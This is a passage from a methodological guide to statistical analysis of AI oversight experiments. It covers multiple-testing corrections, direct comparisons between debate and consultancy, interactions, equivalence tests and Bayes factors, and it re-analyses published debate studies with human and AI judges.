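The last column includes the variation assumed earlier in how much the gain differs across judges and questions. Its values grow faster than those for independent judgments because adding judges doesn't reduce the uncertainty from using only 60 questions. For three contrasts, 48 judges would make 2,880 judgments. Keeping 30 judges and raising the number of questions to 90 would also give about 80% power, with 2,700 judgments.

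Planning with Bonferroni is sensible even if the researchers will use Holm. Holm relaxes the threshold for a contrast only after another contrast has reached significance, which the researchers can't count on.

### Several systems on shared questions

Researchers who compare AI models face a similar problem, because every model answers the same questions and the comparisons are therefore correlated. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations of 3 to 20 systems and compared eleven ways of handling the p-values. One measure was how often the best system tested as significantly different from all the others. For right-or-wrong scores, this averaged 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 22.8% with either Shaffer or Romano-Wolf. Holm therefore improves slightly on Bonferroni with no drawback, but no correction makes up for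 having too little data. The Friedman test followed by Nemenyi comparisons, an older procedure common in machine learning, reached only 7.8%.

Benjamini-Hochberg reached 26.0%, and its familywise error rate also stayed below 5% in the simulations, but that isn't a reason to use it for headline results. When no real differences exist, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate and the familywise error rate are equal. The two rates diverge when some differences are real, as in the example with nine certain successes.

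Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more shared items, and Shaffer when there are fewer items or when any system has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. For simultaneous intervals, he recommends the Šidák correction, which sets the confidence level of each of the m intervals to 0.95^(1/m) and gives very slightly narrower intervals than Bonferroni. A bootstrap alternative did badly in small samples. With 15 right-or-wrong items, its intervals all contained their true values at once only 78% of the time.

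For the twelve-judge study, Shaffer or Holm is a better choice than Romano-Wolf, applied to p-values that already account for variation among both judges and questions. These recommendations depend on the number of items, which are the independent units in Arawjo's work, but the twelve-judge study samples judges as well as questions. Its 60 questions would be enough to suggest Romano-Wolf, but the number of judges is the tighter limit, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

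Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with an omnibus test, a single test of whether any of the models differ, and comparing pairs only if it is significant. In his simulation of four equally good models, the omnibus test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, and Bonferroni-corrected pairwise tests gave at least one false positive 4.2% of the time. But Holm, Shaffer and Tukey control the familywise error rate without an omnibus test, so adding one can only reduce power. His mixed-effects analysis also allows subjects to differ in difficulty but not in how much they favour a particular model. With human judges, this would mean assuming that everyone gains equally from debate.

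### When procedures disagree

Suppose a later study tests four additions to debate, each against plain debate. The p-values below are adjusted, so any under 0.05 is significant.

| Addition | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| Questions from the judge | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| A third round | 0.030 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
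| A written summary | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Bonferroni supports one addition, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg three. A fixed sequence supports none if it starts with the written summary and three if it follows the order of the table. If the samples are large and equal in size, the basic version of Dunnett's procedure, which fits this design, supports only verified quotations.

All these answers come from the same data, and a researcher could plausibly defend any of them afterwards. For example, one who wanted to recommend a third round could say that the study was always exploratory. The FDA's guidance recommends choosing the method in advance, so a preregistration should name the procedure, the tests it covers, their order if that matters, and the analysis that produces the p-values.

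| Design or purpose | Procedure | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One main contrast, fixed in advance | No correction | Ordinary 95% |
| A few contrasts, any of which could be the headline | Holm | Bonferroni or Šidák |
| All pairs of methods, with balanced and independent judgments | Tukey | Tukey |
| All pairs of methods, with repeated judges or uneven data | Shaffer or Holm, on p-values that allow for judges and questions | Bonferroni or Šidák |
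| Several methods against one baseline | Dunnett if balanced and independent, otherwise Holm | Dunnett or Bonferroni |
| Claims with a clear order of importance | Fixed sequence | Bonferroni, or ordinary intervals labelled as unadjusted |
| Main claims followed by secondary ones | Gatekeeping, with Holm inside the secondary group | Bonferroni within each group |
| Many exploratory tests to choose leads for another study | Benjamini-Hochberg | Ordinary intervals labelled as unadjusted |
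| Strongly correlated outcomes, with at least 30 judges | Romano-Wolf, resampling whole judges | Šidák |

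## Testing the difference between methods directly

Corrections for multiple testing limit false positives among the tests that researchers run, but they don't help when researchers leave out a test they need. In studies of oversight methods, that test is often the direct comparison between methods. Researchers compare each method with its own baseline, find a significant improvement with one and not the other, and conclude that the first is better.

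### Why two p-values don't make a comparison

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). It can occur even when the two p-values are far apart. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.005, which most people consider very strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which almost everyone ignores. The two estimates lie 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a difference of 1.53. If the experiments are the same size, the standard error of that difference is √2 times that of either estimate, so the estimates differ by only about 1.08 standard errors (p ≈ 0.28).

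The same thing happens in the twelve-judge study. Before correction, debate significantly beats consultancy (p = 0.035) but not the model's answer alone (p = 0.07). These results don't show that consultancy is worse than the model's answer alone, and the direct comparison finds a difference of only 2 points (p = 0.70).

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, showed that testing each group separately against its own baseline can produce a false difference 50% of the time with two groups and 75% with three. Suppose two methods improve accuracy equally and each separate test has power P. The chance that exactly one test is significant is

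2P(1 − P),

which reaches 50% when P is 50%. With three groups, the chance that the results are not all alike is 1 − 2 × 0.5³ = 75%. Even with 80% power, two equally good methods would appear to differ 32% of the time.

Medical researchers make the same mistake. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes a study whose abstract claimed that a computer presentation worked better than a written handout. The claim came from changes within each group, although the difference between the groups was not significant.

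Two methods that both produce significant results may still differ. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' confidence rose significantly under both methods, by 16 points under consultancy and 10 under debate. Finding out whether that gap is real takes a direct test of the difference.

For two separate groups of judges, the direct test subtracts one gain from the other:

difference in gains = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

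SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two gains. If the same judges use both methods, the researchers calculate the difference for each judge first, as in the twelve-judge study.

### Four times the sample, or sixteen

An interaction is a difference between differences, such as how much more novices benefit from debate than experienced judges do. Interactions are hard to estimate because each one combines four averages, each taken from only part of the data.

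Suppose N independent judgments are split equally between two methods, and each has standard deviation σ. The difference between the methods has a standard error of

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

If half of the judgments under each method come from novices, there are four cells of N/4 judgments, and the interaction has a standard error of

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. An interaction half as large takes sixteen times the sample, because the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's.

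Detecting an overall improvement from 70% to 80% takes 582 independent judgments across two methods. If debate adds 15 points for novices and 5 for experienced judges, the interaction, which is the difference between those gains, is also 10 points, but detecting it takes about 2,300 judgments. If debate instead adds 12.5 and 7.5 points, the interaction is 5 points and detecting it takes about 9,300.

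Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that a study with 80% power for its main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

The factor of sixteen depends on the assumption that interactions are half as large as main effects. In another of Gelman's examples, a treatment has an effect of 40 in one group and none in the other. The average effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, so detecting either one takes the same sample size. Oversight methods could easily produce large interactions. The method described earlier adds 15 points when the model is wrong and subtracts 3 when it is right, an interaction of 18 points. If the model is right on 75% of questions, the overall gain is only 1.5 points, which is much harder to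 detect than the interaction.

A follow-up study that adds a second group often needs a much larger sample than the original. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a follow-up to a study of 100 participants needs 800 if researchers expect the effect to be 70% smaller in the new group. The post suggests that so many small studies seem to find interactions partly because researchers count one significant effect and one non-significant effect as an interaction.

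### Debate and consultancy in Carro and colleagues' experiment

Carro and colleagues report that human judges' 16-point gain in accuracy under debate was significant (adjusted p = 0.028) and that their 2.5-point fall under consultancy was not (adjusted p = 1.0). The published percentages imply these counts:

| Answer before and after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 34 | 23 |
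| Wrong, then right | 19 | 16 |
| Right, then wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong both times | 35 | 23 |
| Total judges | 92 | 80 |

Each p-value comes from McNemar's test, which excludes judges who gave the same answer twice and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. For debate, 19 changes in one direction and 4 in the other give p = 0.0026 before correction. For consultancy, the counts are 16 and 18, which give p = 0.86.

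Two such p-values would often differ even if the methods were equally good. If both truly raised accuracy by 10 points, then with these group sizes and the observed rates of changing answers, about 35% of experiments would find a significant gain only under debate, and about 14% only under consultancy, before any correction.

The counts are enough to test the difference between debate and consultancy directly. Each judge's change is +1, 0 or −1, so the variance of the changes is the share of judges who changed their answer minus the square of the average gain. The standard error of the gain is √((0.250 − 0.163²)/92) ≈ 4.9 percentage points for debate and √((0.425 − 0.025²)/80) ≈ 7.3 points for consultancy. The difference between the gains is 18.8 points, with a standard error of 8.8 points, so p ≈ 0.03.

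The gains under debate and consultancy differ significantly, but comparing their separate confidence intervals would have missed this because the intervals overlap. The interval for the gain runs from about 7 to 26 points under debate and from −17 to 12 under consultancy.

Carro and colleagues name suitable tests for comparing protocols: Fisher's exact test for final accuracy and the Mann–Whitney test for changes in accuracy. On the counts above, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.29 and Mann–Whitney gives p ≈ 0.04. But for single human judges, the paper reports only a comparison between two versions of debate. The team applied the Holm correction within and across protocols, but this can't make up for the missing comparison. If the correction had covered both of these tests, neither result would have been significant.

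For AI judges, the paper does report a comparison of final accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the difference was not significant. The paper concludes in the section heading that debate does not outperform consultancy. The same test on the human judges would not have shown a significant advantage for debate either.

### Adjusting for the starting answers

The two tests disagree because the debate group started 10 points lower. A group with an unusually low first score tends to score higher the second time even without treatment, which is called regression to the mean. Some judges who knew nothing about the topic would have guessed wrong at first and could have guessed right the second time. Average starting accuracy across all the human experiments was 48.5%, and a rise to that average would account for about 7 points of the debate group's 16-point gain.

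A baseline gap of at least 10 points would arise by chance in about one in five randomised experiments of this size. However, the paper doesn't say that participants were randomly assigned to protocols, and average pay differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The groups may have differed for reasons other than chance.

A significance test on the baseline gap wouldn't show whether the gap matters. In a properly randomised trial, any gap is due to chance by definition, so the statistician Douglas Altman called such tests "clearly absurd" in 1985 (quoted in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*). Even a non-significant gap can be crucial if the variable strongly predicts the outcome, according to *Significance Testing for Differences Between Baseline Variables Versus the I2 Test*. The starting answer is such a variable here. Under debate,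 89% of judges who started with the right answer ended with the right answer, compared with 35% of those who started with the wrong one.

A better approach is to adjust for the starting answer. Comparing final accuracies assumes that none of the 10-point gap would have lasted, while comparing gains assumes that all of it would have. A regression estimates the share from the data. Within the two groups, judges who started right were on average 36 points more likely to finish right than those who started wrong, so about 36% of the gap would be expected to last. The adjusted difference is

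8.86 + 0.36 × 9.95 ≈ 12.4 points.

Adjusting for the starting score also gives the smallest standard error, at 7.2 points, compared with 7.6 for final accuracy and 8.8 for gains. Subtracting the starting score adds noise when that score is only weakly related to the final one.

| Debate compared with consultancy | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 | −6 to 24 | 0.24 |
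| Gain in accuracy | 19 | 1.5 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for starting answer | 12 | −2 to 27 | 0.09 |
| The same, with all 324 judges who answered about the debate they read | 11 | −1 to 23 | 0.07 |

All three approaches favour debate, but only one gives a significant result, so researchers need to choose their approach before seeing the data. Adjusting for the starting answer is the best default for a randomised experiment, but it can't remove every difference between groups that were not comparable to begin with. These calculations treat the judges as independent, but they all judged claims from the same ten topics, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

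### The same debates in three conditions

The last row of the table uses two more groups. In the deliberation conditions, judges read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Up to that point, they had done the same thing as the judges in the main debate condition, but the results look very different:

| Condition | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | Adjusted p |
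|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

A direct test of whether the gains from debate differ between the three groups gives p ≈ 0.23, so chance could explain why only the first group's gain was significant. The pooled gain was 10.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 16. This is stronger evidence that debate improves on people's first answers than the headline test provides, but the 16-point gain in the abstract is the largest of the three estimates and probably too high.

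More than tripling the number of debate judges lowers the standard error of the comparison with consultancy only from 7.2 to 6.2 points, because there are still only 80 consultancy judges. Detecting a 10-point advantage with 80% power would take about 340 judges in each condition.

### Keeping right answers

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, which is true of the debate group. Compared with consultancy, however, debate did not correct more errors:

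| Judge's starting answer | Right at the end, debate | Right at the end, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate's advantage is 33 points among judges who started right and −6 points among those who started wrong. The two differ by 39 points, with a standard error of about 14 (p ≈ 0.004). This result is exploratory because the test was chosen after seeing the counts, but it has a plausible explanation. Consultants argue unopposed, so those arguing for the wrong answer can talk judges out of a right one, and those arguing for the right answer can correct a mistake without interference. Splitting the consultancy judgments by which side the consultant argued for would help test this.

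### The power analysis

Carro and colleagues calculated power for the interaction between protocol and prior belief, not for the difference between methods. Their calculation was based on an analysis of variance, a method for comparing averages across several conditions, and required 20 people in each of ten cells, or 200 in all. They report no test of this interaction for human judges.

Twenty people per cell would have been far too few for the paired tests that the paper does report. About a quarter of the debate judges changed their answers, which would be 5 people in a cell of 20. Even if all 5 changed to the right answer, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.0625. With 40 people per protocol and 10 changes, at least 9 would have to go the same way for a significant result. The team recruited more than twice the planned minimum, which made the main debate result possible.

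The experiment had little power to detect an interaction between the oversight method and judges' initial beliefs. Debate raised accuracy by 24.4 points among judges who began with the false general belief about their topic and by 8.5 points among those who began with the correct one. This 16-point difference has a standard error of 9.8 (p ≈ 0.10). Testing whether the difference is larger under debate than under consultancy involves a standard error of 17.7, about double the 8.8 for the simple difference in gains between the two methods. The interaction would have to be about 50 points for the experiment to detect it with 80% power. The paper rightly calls the pattern descriptive.

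The paper is less cautious about judges' confidence, claiming in a heading that judges who start with lower confidence benefit more from debate. The direct tests of this claim gave p-values above 0.15. The extra benefit was only about 4 points, and even with all 324 judges split into two equal groups, the minimum detectable effect would be about 15 points.

For a new experiment, researchers can simulate the comparison between methods that they intend to report. *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs* recommends starting from the average expected in each cell. For an experiment like this one, researchers would also need to estimate how many judges will change their answers in each direction.

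### Votes made from earlier judgments

The largest reported gains come from voting. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% under majority vote and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence, both with adjusted p = 0.028. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from judges who had seen the same debate in the main debate condition or before deliberation, then counted their votes, so they recruited no one specifically for the voting conditions.

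Majority voting reuses judgments from the other conditions, so its result does not separately confirm that debate works. The experiment also does not show that voting is better than a single judge. Majority voting ended 4.9 points above the main debate condition, but that difference would have a standard error of nearly 8 points even if the two samples were independent.

Voting probably still improves accuracy slightly. The 324 judges were right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the reported 62.5%. To measure the benefit properly, researchers could compare each group's vote with the average accuracy of its own three members, which cancels differences in skill and question difficulty. They could also repeat the analysis over many random groupings, so that the result doesn't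 depend on which judges were grouped together.

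## Reporting a result that leans towards no effect

Comparisons between oversight methods often give an estimate near zero or a non-significant test result. Such a result is compatible with no difference between the methods, but it may be just as compatible with a large one, so readers need to know which differences the data rule out.

### What "not significant" can hide

The researchers in the twelve-judge study would adopt debate for a gain of at least 10 points. Suppose a loss of 10 points would also matter to them, because it would be a reason to warn others. None of the following results is significant, but they support different conclusions:

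| Observed gain (points) | 90% interval | Gain of 10 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −12 to 4 | Ruled out | Possible |
| 4 | −4 to 12 | Possible | Ruled out |
| 0 | −8 to 8 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 2, from a version with three judges | −13 to 17 | Possible | Possible |

The first result is enough to decide against adopting debate, though it doesn't show whether debate does harm. The second makes a larger study worthwhile. The third shows that the methods are equivalent for the researchers' purposes, and the fourth is inconclusive. Many papers would describe all four as "no significant difference", but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) distinguishes the same four cases.

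### The equivalence test

An equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated margin in both directions. The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). One test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other checks the same for a gain. Both must be significant at the 5% level, so the p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two.

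The same procedure works with a confidence interval. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, the methods are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

Suppose the twelve-judge study finds a gain of 2 points, with the standard error of 4.95 points from the planning stage. The 90% interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 4.95, or about −6 to +10 points. The result depends on the margin:

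| Margin (points) | p for ruling out a loss this large | p for ruling out a gain this large | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.27 | Not shown |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.053 | Not shown |
| 15 | Below 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |

With a margin of 5 points, the study can rule out neither a relevant gain nor a relevant loss. With the researchers' own margin of 10 points, it rules out a relevant loss but narrowly fails to rule out a relevant gain. Their plan specifies the t-distribution for twelve judges, which widens the interval to −7 to 11 points.

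*Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends calculating the p-value for several margins, as in the table, to show how much the conclusion depends on the margin. But the researchers still have to fix the main margin before they see the data. Otherwise they could choose 11 points here and declare the methods equivalent.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) has a good solution for results without a margin fixed in advance. For each null result, the paper reports the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval, and calls it an exclusion bound instead of claiming equivalence. One effect was 0.21 standard deviations, significantly above zero, with an exclusion bound of 0.34, so the effect is probably real, but the data rule out anything larger than 0.34. The paper treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful, as with one of ±0.43.

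### Why twelve judges can't show equivalence within 5 points

Showing that two methods are nearly the same takes a lot of data. If the true difference is zero, 80% power for equivalence requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ²,

where p is the accuracy under both methods and Δ is the margin. The second multiplier is 1.282 instead of 0.84 because an estimate can miss the margin on either side, which leaves 10% for each. With 70% accuracy and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives about 1,440 independent judgments per method. With a margin of 10 points, it gives 360. If debate truly added 2 points, the 5-point margin would require about 2,800.

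The twelve-judge study cannot show equivalence within 5 points, because its 90% interval is about 16 points wide and can't fit between −5 and +5. Even with the 10-point margin, the study would show equivalence less than 30% of the time if debate made no difference.

Asking the same judges more questions wouldn't solve the problem. The 5-point margin requires a standard error of about 1.7 points, but variation between the twelve judges keeps it above 2.3. Even with unlimited questions, power would reach only about 40%. Under the assumptions of the twelve-judge study, an adequate design would need about 60 judges answering 235 questions each, or roughly 14,000 judgments across the three methods. A team that can't collect that many can still report its interval, but it shouldn't promise to show that two methods are equally good.

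### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, so it can measure support for the null hypothesis, which a non-significant p-value can't. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of "no difference" means the observed result was three times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative.

To calculate it, the researchers must say how large they would expect a difference to be if there is one. Suppose they give the possible gains a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference is then

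BF = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−d²τ²/[2SE²(τ² + SE²)]),

where d is the observed gain. For a gain of 2 points and a standard error of 4.95, the choice of τ makes a large difference:

| τ (points) | Bayes factor for no difference | Probability of no difference, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 50 | 9.4 | 90% |

The data are the same in every row. In the last row, the alternative puts most of its probability on differences of more than 20 points. Differences that large would fit the data badly, so "no difference" looks good in comparison. The alternative also includes gains of more than 30 points, which are impossible when accuracy starts at 70%. A researcher could support the null hypothesis just by choosing a vague enough alternative.

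Estimates of the gain depend less on this choice. If the researchers drop the hypothesis of exactly zero gain and use only the normal prior, the probability that the true gain lies within 5 points of zero is 71% with τ = 10 and 67% with τ = 20. A Bayes factor is still useful if the researchers fix its prior in advance, explain it and report the result under one or two other priors. Software such as *baymedr* (2019) can also test whether the gain lies within a range, such as 5 points either side of zero. This is often closer to the practical question than whether the gain is exactly zero.

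### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers respond to a non-significant result by calculating the study's power as if the observed effect were the true one. They take a high value of this "observed power" as evidence that there is no effect, and a low value as a sign that the study was too small.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment. They showed that this observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, because for a given test it depends only on the p-value. In a standard two-sided test, p = 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of about 50%, p = 0.20 to 25% and p = 0.50 to 10%. The gain of 2 points in the twelve-judge study has p = 0.69, so its observed power is 7%.

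Using observed power as evidence for the null hypothesis also leads to a contradiction. Suppose two studies both find a gain of 8 points, with standard errors of 4.95 and 8. The first has p = 0.11 and observed power of 37%, while the second has p = 0.32 and observed power of 17%. Judged by observed power, the first study gives better support for "no effect", because it had more power and still found no significant effect. But its p-value is lower, so it gives stronger evidence against "no effect".

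Hoenig and Heisey similarly object to treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. The twelve-judge study can detect a gain of 14 points with 80% power. If it found a non-significant gain of 9 points, the 95% interval would run from −1 to 19, so a true gain of 15 or more would remain quite possible, even though a study of this size would usually detect a gain that large.

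Replication Index's blog post *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test but argues that people cite Hoenig and Heisey's article too broadly. A later post, *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), correctly adds that a power calculation isn't automatically invalid because it was done after data collection. The twelve-judge study's power of about 50% to detect 10 points describes its design, regardless of when it is calculated, because the 10 points didn't come from the results. This power figure helps explain why the study may have missed a useful effect, but the confidence interval is still the better guide to which effects remain possible.

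### Two experiments on short debates

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published two results on debate that lean towards no effect, and both papers' titles state without qualification that debate doesn't help. The evidence for the first result is stronger than the paper shows, while the second result is harder to assess.

In the single-turn experiment, 14 paid writers read long stories and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters. They also picked one to three short quotations as evidence. Judges had 90 seconds with the story, either alone, with the quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. The main results appear only in a chart, but an appendix breaks accuracy down by how Parrish and colleagues chose the wrong answer:

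| Why they chose the wrong answer | Story alone | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers found it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy in every row. About half of the questions belong in the last row, so the overall loss was between 2 and 3 points. The paper gives no interval or test for this contrast, but the released data cover 1,472 questions, each with three judges per condition, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. With the spreads assumed for the twelve-judge study, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and the 90% interval about −5 to −1. Differences between the 14 writers would widen the interval somewhat, but a gain of 5 points from the arguments is very unlikely.

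However, judges who saw both quotations and arguments did better than those who saw only the story, by 1 to 5 points. The writers chose the quotations to support their side, which is part of what a debater does. The experiment therefore shows that the written arguments didn't help judges who had the quotations, which is a narrower claim than the title's. The wording in the discussion section is more careful: the study is "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate.

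The two-turn experiment added written counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Parrish and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. After reading the counter-arguments, or spending the same stage without any arguments, the judges gave these answers:

| Incentive to abstain when unsure | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
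| Weak | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

With abstentions excluded, accuracy was about 3 points lower with arguments than without them under the weak incentive, and almost identical under the strong one. An analysis of variance found no significant effects or interactions. Yet the paper says that arguments made accuracy slightly worse under the weak incentive and had no effect under the strong one. The data don't adequately support either statement, and without a significant interaction, they don't show that the incentive changed the effect of the arguments.

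The paper gives no interval here either. The degrees of freedom in one of its tests imply that the test included only 13 judges. If their gains had a standard deviation of 8 points, a 90% interval would extend at least 4 points each way, however many questions they answered. The experiment probably rules out a 10-point gain, which is a much weaker conclusion than "no effect". The abstract concludes that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, even though the judges had seen debate in only one written format.

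Later papers tend to repeat the short summary of a null result without its interval. Four years after the two papers appeared, Carro and colleagues cited them as showing that short debates "fail to improve judge accuracy". A reader of that sentence can't tell that one result comes from thousands of judgments per condition and the other from a small panel.

### Four unsupported hypotheses

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment tested eight planned hypotheses on 192 people. Half of them saw the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. The results supported four of the hypotheses: judges became more accurate after talking to the model, gave more probability to the right answer, moved towards the model's answer, and moved less when that answer was wrong.

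The results table in the extended version by Recchia and colleagues lists "No" for each of the other four hypotheses, but the data contradict only one of them. That hypothesis predicted that people with the model would beat the model alone, but they did significantly worse (p = 0.007). The other three predicted benefits from seeing both arguments. Their tests were non-significant (p-values from 0.35 to 0.48), which leaves those hypotheses open.

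People who saw both arguments were 4 points more accurate than the others, with a published 90% interval from about −1 to 9 points. The experiment therefore rules out any serious loss of accuracy but leaves open a useful gain. "No overall advantage" accurately describes the significance tests, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the arguments made no difference.

An exploratory analysis found the benefit on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), and this benefit is consistent with the overall result. Each person answered four questions, and the model was wrong on one of them. A 16-point gain on that question and no change on the others would produce an overall gain of 4 points, exactly the observed difference. The finding would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, so it is a strong lead, but the researchers didn't predict it. The conference version's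 abstract omits this finding and limits the null results to the protocols and settings tested.

The second experiment, on research guidelines written by the model, supports a stronger claim than the one Recchia and colleagues make, which is that they found no evidence that the guidelines improved performance. Mean accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without, and the standard deviations of 6 and 4 points imply a standard error of about 1 point. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to just above 0. It widens to about −5 to 3 if we allow for new questions, whose gains might have a standard deviation of 15 points. Either way, the data rule out the 8-point improvement that the team designed the study to detect, and they could have reported this in the abstract.

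It is less clear whether the guidelines did harm. A t-test on how far each person moved towards the right answer gave p = 0.09, while the team's mixed model gave p = 0.010 for the same comparison. The mixed model assumed that everyone in a group improved equally, so the t-test result is safer to rely on.

### A wide interval read as agreement

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate about one claim helps people judge a related claim on the same topic. After the debate, 57.6% of judges were right about the debated claim, and 58.4% of a separate group were right about a related one. The difference was −0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3. The paper describes the interval as wide and centred around zero, "suggesting that debate's beneficial effect transfers across related subtopics."

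Transfer would produce an estimate near zero, but the interval also includes a complete failure to transfer. If accuracy on the related claim were truly 13 points lower, it would be about 44%, below the 50% that judges would reach by guessing. The related-claim group also doesn't provide evidence of a benefit by itself, because its accuracy wasn't significantly above chance (adjusted p = 1.0; interval 49% to 67%).

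An equivalence test gives p ≈ 0.28, so it doesn't show that accuracy was the same for both kinds of claim to within 5 points. Showing that would take about 1,670 independent judges per group, and the experiment had 92 and 89. The transfer question is interesting and new, but the result should be reported as inconclusive.

### Wording the result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a clinical-style trial from another area of AI safety, is a useful model for reporting such a result. The trial randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory work with or without AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The results section reports these counts and a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. It also notes that low completion rates limited the study's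 power, and labels a later pooled analysis as post hoc.

The abstract is worded slightly less carefully. Hong and colleagues write there that the AI models "did not substantially increase" completion, although the interval for the main outcome includes more than a doubling. They had this interval, but the abstract gives the two percentages and a p-value without it.

The researchers in the twelve-judge study could report their 2-point gain like this:

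- **Abstract:** "Judges were right 72% of the time after a debate and 70% with the model's answer alone (difference 2 points, 90% interval −7 to 11). We could not determine whether debate brings the 10-point gain that would justify its cost."
- **Results:** "The planned test found no significant difference (p = 0.69, 95% interval −9 to 13). With our preregistered margin of 10 points, the data rule out a loss (p = 0.02) but not a gain (p = 0.07), so we did not establish equivalence."
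- **Limitations:** "With twelve judges and 60 questions, we had about a 50% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. A larger study could still find a useful gain."

The p-values here differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they use the t-distribution. Other common phrases need more support than a non-significant test can give:

| Phrase | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Debate does not help" | An interval that ends below the smallest useful gain |
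| "The methods perform equally well" | A 90% interval entirely inside a margin fixed in advance |
| "We found no evidence that debate helps" | The interval next to it, since a tiny study could say the same |
| "Accuracy trended upwards" | Better data, since the phrase treats a non-significant gain as a finding |

### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in the paper or its appendix:

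- The estimate and interval for every planned contrast, whether or not it was significant.
- The number of judges, questions, source texts and judgments behind each contrast, with dropouts and exclusions.
- How the interval allows for repeated judges and questions, and whether it applies to new ones.
- The smallest effect of interest, the reason for it and the date on which the researchers fixed it.
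- For null-leaning results, the equivalence margin and both one-sided p-values, or an exclusion bound if there was no margin.
- The planned power, with the effect size and the exact test it refers to.
- The full list of tests, marked as main, secondary or exploratory, and any correction.
- Every departure from the preregistered plan.
- A link to the anonymised judgments and the analysis code.

### Results that nobody sees

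Careful wording can't help if results that lean towards no effect stay unpublished. Suppose many teams run the twelve-judge study and debate truly adds 5 points. About 17% of the teams will get a significant result. If all of those teams publish but only one in five of the others does, about half of the published studies will be significant, and the average published gain will be 8 points. Combining the published studies would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on 8 points. A laboratory that needed 7 points to justify the cost would then adopt debate by mistake.

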